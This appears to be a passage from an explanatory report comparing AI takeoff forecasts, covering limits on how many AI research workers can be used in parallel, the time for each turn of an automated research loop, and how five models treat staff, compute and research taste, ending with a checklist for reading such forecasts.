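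The amount of useful research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the workers or the technology for using them in parallel. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, because their number grew slowly enough for methods of organizing them to keep up. An AI workforce that grew a thousandfold in a few years could exceed the number of workers that the technology can use in parallel. Raising that limit also takes research, which is subject to the same limit.

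Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI workers, the ceiling makes no difference, and the usual test of r applies. If it rises more slowly than the number of AI workers but still faster than technology as a whole, progress speeds up without limit, but later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster but won't make it keep accelerating.

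A simple formula, which is illustrative and not Trammell's, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the number of AI workers grows in proportion to A, but the number who can usefully work at once grows only as A^φ (phi). The growth rate of algorithms is then proportional to A^(λφ−β), so it rises only if φ is greater than β/λ, which is about 0.72 when λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The table assumes that the ceiling applies from the start and that the first doubling still takes about 4.5 months.

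| φ | Growth in useful workers when the workforce doubles | Each doubling of algorithms compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 0.85 | 1.8 times | 12% shorter | 35 months |
| 0.72 | 1.65 times | About the same | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 24% longer | Never; the pace halves after about 19 months |

The minimum φ is 1/r. φ has to exceed 0.83 if r is 1.2, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and 0.53 if r is 1.9. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a fully automated loop to speed up on a fixed stock of chips.

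Nobody has measured φ or anything like it. Trammell's proposed experiment, in which growing groups of AI agents work on the same training problem, would show where the ceiling is today. To find out how fast it can rise, researchers would also have to give the agents better coordination tools and see how many more become useful. The experiment would need to account for easy improvements running out, which also slows progress on a single problem and could be mistaken for crowding.

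### Why AI workers might raise the ceiling

Trammell expects a one-time jump in the ceiling when AI workers replace people, because new copies of an AI worker start with everything that existing copies know. The ceiling would still be finite, but a large enough jump could postpone the problem until after much of a takeoff. If the new ceiling were 1,000 times what the initial AI workforce needed, the workforce could double about ten times before reaching it. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings. The acceleration could then begin even if the ceiling stopped growing, but how far it went would depend on the ceiling's growth.

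The ceiling limits only how many AI workers can work at once, so they could still become more skilled. Trammell notes that they could improve their research taste much faster than people do. Better AI workers would choose more useful experiments and waste less of one another's time. In the illustration with φ = 0.6, progress would fade if only the number of useful workers grew. But if every doubling of algorithms also made each AI worker about 13% more productive, the pace would hold steady, and a larger gain would increase it.

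When extra workers no longer help, a laboratory can also run fewer, faster copies of its AI. Trammell adds that AI workers presumably won't leave to found a competitor, so the laboratory would keep everything they learn. They might also coordinate better than people, since they could rely less on meetings and summaries.

Copies of today's AI models tend to think alike, which reduces these advantages. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects further training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

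### The time for one turn of the loop

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, examines a different limit in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the Jones equation, every improvement begins to speed up research immediately. But a laboratory has to develop an improvement, build it into a new AI system and put that system to work before it can speed up further research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

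AI can become infinitely capable in a finite time only if turns keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. If every turn took at least a day, for example, at most 365 could fit into a year. Each turn adds a finite improvement, so the total for the year would also be finite, however large each improvement was.

The turns also have to get shorter quickly. If the first turn takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. Eleven turns take about three years, and 31 take about four. But if each turn takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns fit into two years, and even a small fixed improvement per turn would add up to infinite improvement in that time.

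Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a loop in 1985. He imagined AI workers who double the speed of computers in two years. The workers run on those computers, so they need only one year for the next doubling and half a year for the one after that. Computer speed would become infinite after four years. Ord points out that this couldn't happen in practice, partly because factories need time to produce each new generation of chips.

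Algorithms don't need new factories, so they can shorten the loop more easily. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that more efficient methods could make training runs and experiments shorter and shorter, allowing progress to keep speeding up. Past efficiency gains support the claim that runs and experiments could get shorter, but laboratories have often used such gains to train larger models instead of finishing sooner.

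Ord doubts that the time needed for any important loop can shrink towards zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but he expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly unless the underlying model also changes. Each kind of loop can probably become much faster before it reaches a minimum time.

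Ord therefore expects an explosion to have several phases, if one happens at all. Progress first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then speeds up as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get shorter, progress may settle into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities. In a July 2026 podcast interview with Wiblin, he said that the loop probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he didn't rule one out.

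This also limits what laboratories can learn from measuring the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A product above 1 shows that progress is speeding up now, but not how long this will last, because the numbers could change as AI becomes more capable. Ord considers such measurements useful but limited evidence, and suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report how long their loops take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

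A minimum turn time would still allow very fast progress. Suppose each turn in Chan and colleagues' calculation doubles the quality of algorithms and can't take less than a month. Doublings would take less and less time for about 15 months, then continue at one a month, which is 4.5 times the starting pace. Algorithms would then improve about 4,100-fold a year, compared with about sixfold at the start. Ord similarly points out that even if AI only made progress ten times as fast, a decade's worth of human research would happen every year.

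## Comparing how takeoff models treat staff and compute

Published estimates of how long a takeoff would last range from less than a year to more than ten. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how capable AI can become, and partly because they make different assumptions about staff and chips. One forecaster assumes the laboratory keeps hiring, another assumes its staff stays fixed, and a third doesn't include staff in the model.

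Five models cover most of these choices. In 2023, Tom Davidson modeled both AI research and the wider economy, and summarized the work for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated the speed of the takeoff in the *AI 2027* scenario. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden built a simulation for Forethought that starts when AI already does all of the research. The AI Futures Project then replaced the *AI 2027* forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which it revised in 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* cuts that model's 33 parameters to 8.

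| Model | Human headcount | Crowding | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Grows about 25% a year, but matters less as AI takes over tasks | λ = 0.7 | Grows; scarce experiment compute can hold back algorithms | Median of 3 years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do them all |
| *AI 2027* forecast (April 2025) | Fixed in the baseline without AI | A direct guess: 30 times the workers triple the pace | Fixed | About 1 year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence |
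| Forethought simulation (August 2025) | None, because AI workers have replaced everyone | λ = 0.6, or 0.3 after allowing for fixed compute | Fixed | 57% chance of 3 years' worth of progress in 1 year or less |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Grows ever more slowly, and drops out in stages | Coding labour to the power of about 0.5 | Grows ever more slowly | 26% chance of superintelligence within 1 year of fully automated coding, and 43% within 3 years |
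| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Exponent on labour of about 0.1 to 0.35 | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly | AI does 99% of AI research in 2032; no estimate of takeoff |

The results in the last column aren't directly comparable, because takeoff starts and ends at different points in each model. Davidson's takeoff begins when AI could readily do a fifth of all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland's begins with a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that a company's best engineer does. It ends with superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Davidson also guessed that going from AI that matches professionals at nearly everything to superintelligence would take less than a year, which roughly agrees with Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for that step.

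### Two early forecasts

Davidson measures how far AI has to go in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. His best guess was that an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do a fifth of them. Growing investment in people and chips would close that gap in about 12 years if AI didn't help with research, and in about 5 if it did. When he ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, the median was 3 years, with a tenth of runs taking less than 10 months and another tenth more than 12 years.

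In Davidson's model, staff growth of 25% a year more than triples the human labour in software research over a five-year takeoff, and the model multiplies this by the gain from AI. Leading laboratories have grown much faster than 25% a year, and compute and algorithms have also improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model originally put AI that can do everything at 2040, but with newer data its median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

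Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people alone would need for each step, with the number of researchers and the chips held fixed. They then divided this time by a "progress multiplier", the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. The multiplier rises as AI improves. All figures in the table are medians.

| Step | Years for people alone | Progress multiplier | Years with AI |
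|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

In the second row, 19 years of human work would take about nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and about four weeks at 250. Because the multiplier rises during the step, the step takes between three and four months.

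By these estimates, a fixed human staff with a fixed supply of chips would need more than a century to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. But the estimates are extremely uncertain. The 80% interval for the last step alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

The calculation also uses two different baselines. The number of years people alone would need is based on a fixed staff, but the multiplier is defined by comparing AI-assisted research with a staff that keeps growing on trend. The multiplier is lower when measured against that larger staff, so dividing by it makes the takeoff look slower than it should. This hardly matters in a one-year takeoff. If the staff grew 2.7-fold over the year, Forethought's exponent of 0.3 would make the larger staff only 35% more productive, a small difference compared with multipliers in the hundreds.

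Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for crowding and compute without a formula when they estimated the multiplier of 25 for a superhuman researcher. They estimated that making everyone 30 times as fast would speed up progress sevenfold if the chips stayed the same. Having 30 times as many workers would multiply that by 3, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. They then lowered the estimate to allow for AI workers sharing the same blind spots. Their first two guesses correspond to exponents of 0.57 on speed and 0.32 on the number of workers, close to the 0.5 and 0.3 in Forethought's simulation.

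### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model separates two kinds of research work. Coding covers writing, running and monitoring experiments. Research taste, in this model, covers choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies the two:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput comes from a CES formula, in which scarce compute or scarce labour holds back the other:

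experiment throughput = [α · (K^0.65)^ρ + (1−α) · (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

L is the combined coding labour of people and AI, with an exponent of 0.5 to account for crowding, and K is experiment compute. The exponent of 0.65 means extra chips also bring diminishing returns, which the simpler CES formula leaves out. The growth rate of S, the quality of algorithms, is research effort divided by S^β, as in the Jones equation.

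In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until then, human engineers remain valuable because the tasks AI can't do strongly limit coding labour.

People still choose most of the experiments in the second stage, which ends when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. The third stage lasts from then until superintelligence, and only AI labour, AI taste and compute affect its speed.

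Headcount is an outside input to the model. The AI Futures Project expects human labour and compute to keep growing, but more slowly over time, which makes later takeoffs slower. When a reader changed a setting that mainly affects when coding becomes automated, the time from automated coding to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than 4. One of the modellers attributed this mostly to slower compute growth by that date, and said slower staff growth mattered less.

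With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the median in the *AI 2027* forecast. Lifland himself expects a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts. He raises the chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding from the model's 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

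In the first version of the model, better algorithms improved the leading AI immediately. The 2026 update slows takeoff by simulating the training run needed to put them into use, a delay similar to Ord's generation time. The AI Futures Project reports that very fast takeoffs became less likely as a result. One of the modellers also allows for serial steps that the model may have missed. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a six-month minimum on the time from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

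### How taste relieves a shortage of both people and chips

Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a laboratory can learn more without adding coders or chips. This matters most when both are fixed. The illustrative table uses the throughput formula, with equal weights on labour and compute, to show how much of each a laboratory would need to match a given improvement in taste.

| Improvement in taste | Coders needed for the same gain, with the same chips | Experiment compute needed, with the same coders |
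|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19 times as many | 10 times as much |
| 3.7 times | 370 times as many | 94 times as much |
| 10 times | 140,000 times as many | 9,000 times as much |

The middle row matters because 3.7 is the model's original estimate of how much better a 99.9th-percentile researcher's taste is than a median researcher's. Raising everyone at a laboratory from median taste to that level would speed up research as much as multiplying the number of coders by hundreds.

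In the model, AI taste adds little at first because AI replaces only the judgement of people whose taste is worse than its own. With the 3.7 figure, an AI of median taste would raise the staff's average taste by only about 12%, while one at the 99.9th percentile would raise it 3.4-fold.

One objection, based on Amdahl's law, is that the work AI can't speed up limits research as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this would be true if AI ran the same experiments as people, but AI with better research taste could choose more useful ones. If the experiments were three times as useful, progress would triple even if each one took as long as before. Their answer works only if AI can improve the choice of experiments, which is one of the last things people still do better than AI.

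In the third stage, taste can also feed back on itself. Better algorithms produce AI with better taste, which finds the next algorithms sooner. The AI Futures Project calls it a "taste-only singularity" if this loop alone would make progress speed up, with no extra chips or coding. That happens when taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case of December 2025, each doubling of effective compute multiplied taste by 2^0.248, or 1.19, but made further progress harder by a factor of 2^0.315, or 1.24. Each doubling of taste would therefore take about 20% longer than the one before:

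2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

The doublings became shorter in 38% of the simulations. In the other 62%, growing compute could still carry AI to superintelligence, but more slowly.

A modest change in the inputs can reverse the median result. The model estimates how fast AI taste improves using the "taste slope", which is how quickly AI moves up through the human range, and the ratio of taste at the top of that range to taste in the middle. The next table is another illustration. It starts from the 20% figure, assumes that figure came from a slope of 2.1 and a ratio of 3.7, and changes only these two inputs to the modellers' 2026 estimates.

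| Source of taste estimates | Taste slope | Top taste compared with median | Each doubling of taste compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 20% longer |
| Lifland, 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 7% longer |
| A third modeller, 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 11% shorter |

So three people who use the same model and similar evidence disagree on whether taste alone would keep progress speeding up.

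There is still little evidence about AI's research taste. Lifland raised his estimates because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on research tasks with answers that a computer can check. Anthropic's earlier test was less encouraging, because Claude rarely improved on a person's choice of next step when that choice was already strong.

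One commenter on the model questioned whether taste is a general skill. On this view, researchers develop taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and their taste goes out of date as methods change. AI workers could learn some taste from textbooks and interviews with experts, but would then need new experiments to keep it current. A shortage of compute would therefore slow the growth of taste, so taste would make up for less of the shortage than the model implies.

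### Two models without research taste

Forethought's simulation converts every improvement in AI, including better judgement, into an equivalent number of extra copies, so it has no separate term for taste. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural way to measure research ability. But the conversion keeps the simulation simple, with AI labour growing in proportion to improvements in algorithms, compute staying fixed, and no people involved.

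In Forethought's model, the pace of AI progress depends mainly on three inputs. The first is the immediate speed-up when AI workers take over, estimated at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is the returns to research, with a median estimate of 1.2. The third is how much algorithms can improve before they reach their limits, estimated at between a million-fold and ten quadrillion-fold.

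The immediate speed-up alone is enough to reproduce most of the one-year result. Forethought assumes that algorithms account for half of AI progress, so making three years' progress in one year requires algorithms to improve six times as fast as before. Forethought's range for the immediate speed-up gives a 60% chance that it is at least that large, and the full simulation gives a 57% chance of three years' progress. For ten years' progress, the figures are 17% and 18%. Over a year, the simulation runs in which the speed-up grows roughly offset those in which it fades.

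Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. Making three years of progress in four months would require algorithms to improve 18 times as fast. The immediate speed-up is that large only 21% of the time, but the simulation gives a 41% chance of making that much progress in four months because progress keeps accelerating. A reader who doubts this continued acceleration should lower the four-month estimate much more than the one-year estimate.

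In METR's model, by contrast, AI does a growing share of the work but never all of it, and the human staff moves to whatever remains. When AI does 99% of the work, each person gets as much done as 100 people would without AI. The model combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas formula. METR designed it to forecast when AI will do nearly all AI research, and warns that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman research taste makes research far more efficient.

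Because headcount stays in the formula, the model can be used to compare a hiring freeze with a compute freeze. Near the middle of METR's ranges, the exponents are about 0.21 on labour and 0.69 on compute. Between the start of 2026 and the start of 2029, staff grows eightfold and compute nearly 18-fold:

8^0.21 ≈ 1.6 and 17.6^0.69 ≈ 7.2

Research output in 2029 would be about 36% lower without hiring and about 86% lower without new chips. These figures count only the direct effects, not the delay to automation that slower research would cause. The small exponent on labour also limits how much AI can help. Going from no automation to 99% would raise research output only about 2.6-fold if compute stayed the same.

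### Which assumptions change the results most

In the AI Futures Model, the time from automated coding to superintelligence depends most on the taste slope. Several other inputs could stretch it beyond six and a half years, including how much better top researchers are than median ones, how good AI taste is when coding becomes automated, how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow research, and how much unlimited coding labour would speed research up. The 90% interval for that speedup runs from 2 to 201 times, so it includes both a severe compute bottleneck and a very mild one.

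The AI Futures Model's median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the date from Kokotajlo and Lifland's previous timelines model, partly because the two models treat staff and compute differently. Slower projected growth in staff and compute added about one year, and including experiment compute, which the old model had left out, added about another. New estimates of other inputs added a third year. The remaining two years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI help, partly because the old model had assumed that ideas don't get harder to find.

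In METR's sensitivity test, two inputs delayed automation most: how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much AI has to improve before it can do a larger share of the work. The relative weight given to labour and compute made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model. This might not hold for a laboratory with fixed staff or fixed chips. METR didn't vary the growth schedule for staff or compute between runs, so its test doesn't show what would happen if either stopped growing.

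None of the five models has a separate limit on how many workers can usefully work at once, which Trammell describes as a missing parameter. Adding one would affect forecasts most if they rely on huge numbers of AI workers, and least if most of the progress comes from research taste.

### Small surveys and the modellers' replies

Many of these inputs rest on the answers of a few people. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of how much a compute shortage slows research draws on a poll of six AI safety researchers. With a tenth of the compute, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of the current pace. The forecasters lowered this to 40% because research at leading companies probably needs more compute. Their figures for the value of better researchers come from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The AI Futures Model supports its assumption that taste keeps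 rising by the same proportion for each step up the human range with a survey of 12 people.

Modellers also use personal judgement to decide which estimates to keep. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three ways to estimate the multiplier for a superhuman researcher. They rejected one result, 417, because they thought it was too high, and chose 25 because the other two methods gave 26 and 24. The agreement between those two is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best.

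Forethought similarly derives its median of 1.2 for the returns to research by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It raises the estimate to 4 to account for more capable AI and improvements to later training, then lowers it to 1.2 to account for fixed compute and ideas running out. Progress stops speeding up if the returns are 1, which is 17% below the median, and any one of these adjustments could easily be wrong by more than that. Davidson and Houlden warn of "garbage in, garbage out" and put little faith in the exact numbers.

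The modellers mostly accept the criticism but think modelling takeoff is still worthwhile. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that nobody can forecast takeoff without judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. A model at least makes the guesses explicit, and readers can enter their own on the project's website. Kokotajlo considers the AI Futures Model the best available but trusts its takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when coding will be automated. He also thinks disagreements about how to build such models currently matter more than better estimates of their inputs.

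In 2026, the AI Futures Project added a further defence by estimating the date of automated coding in three ways: from the length of tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from company revenue. All three gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for each, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They also found that AI has progressed about 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. That is a fairly good record for the years before a takeoff, but it isn't a test of the takeoff itself.

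METR found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions still hold in a considerably simpler model, so they are less likely to result from a quirk in the original's 33 parameters. This result is weaker evidence that the inputs are right, because METR took its own inputs from other models and from informally asking people.

### A checklist for reading a takeoff forecast

- **Which staff is fixed?** Check whether headcount is constant in the forecast itself or only in a baseline without AI, and when people stop mattering. In Forethought's simulation they have already gone, so it can't show the effect of a hiring freeze.
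- **Which compute is fixed?** A forecast may hold compute for experiments constant while compute for training or AI workers grows. A result with fixed compute will usually be too slow for a laboratory that is still adding chips.
- **Does AI multiply speed, number or skill?** In the throughput formula with equal weights and fixed chips, ten times as many coders make research 1.7 times as fast. Coders who are ten times as fast make it 2.9 times as fast, and taste that is ten times better makes it 10 times as fast.
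- **When does the clock start and stop?** A three-year takeoff that begins when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks may be faster than a one-year takeoff that begins when AI can do all coding.
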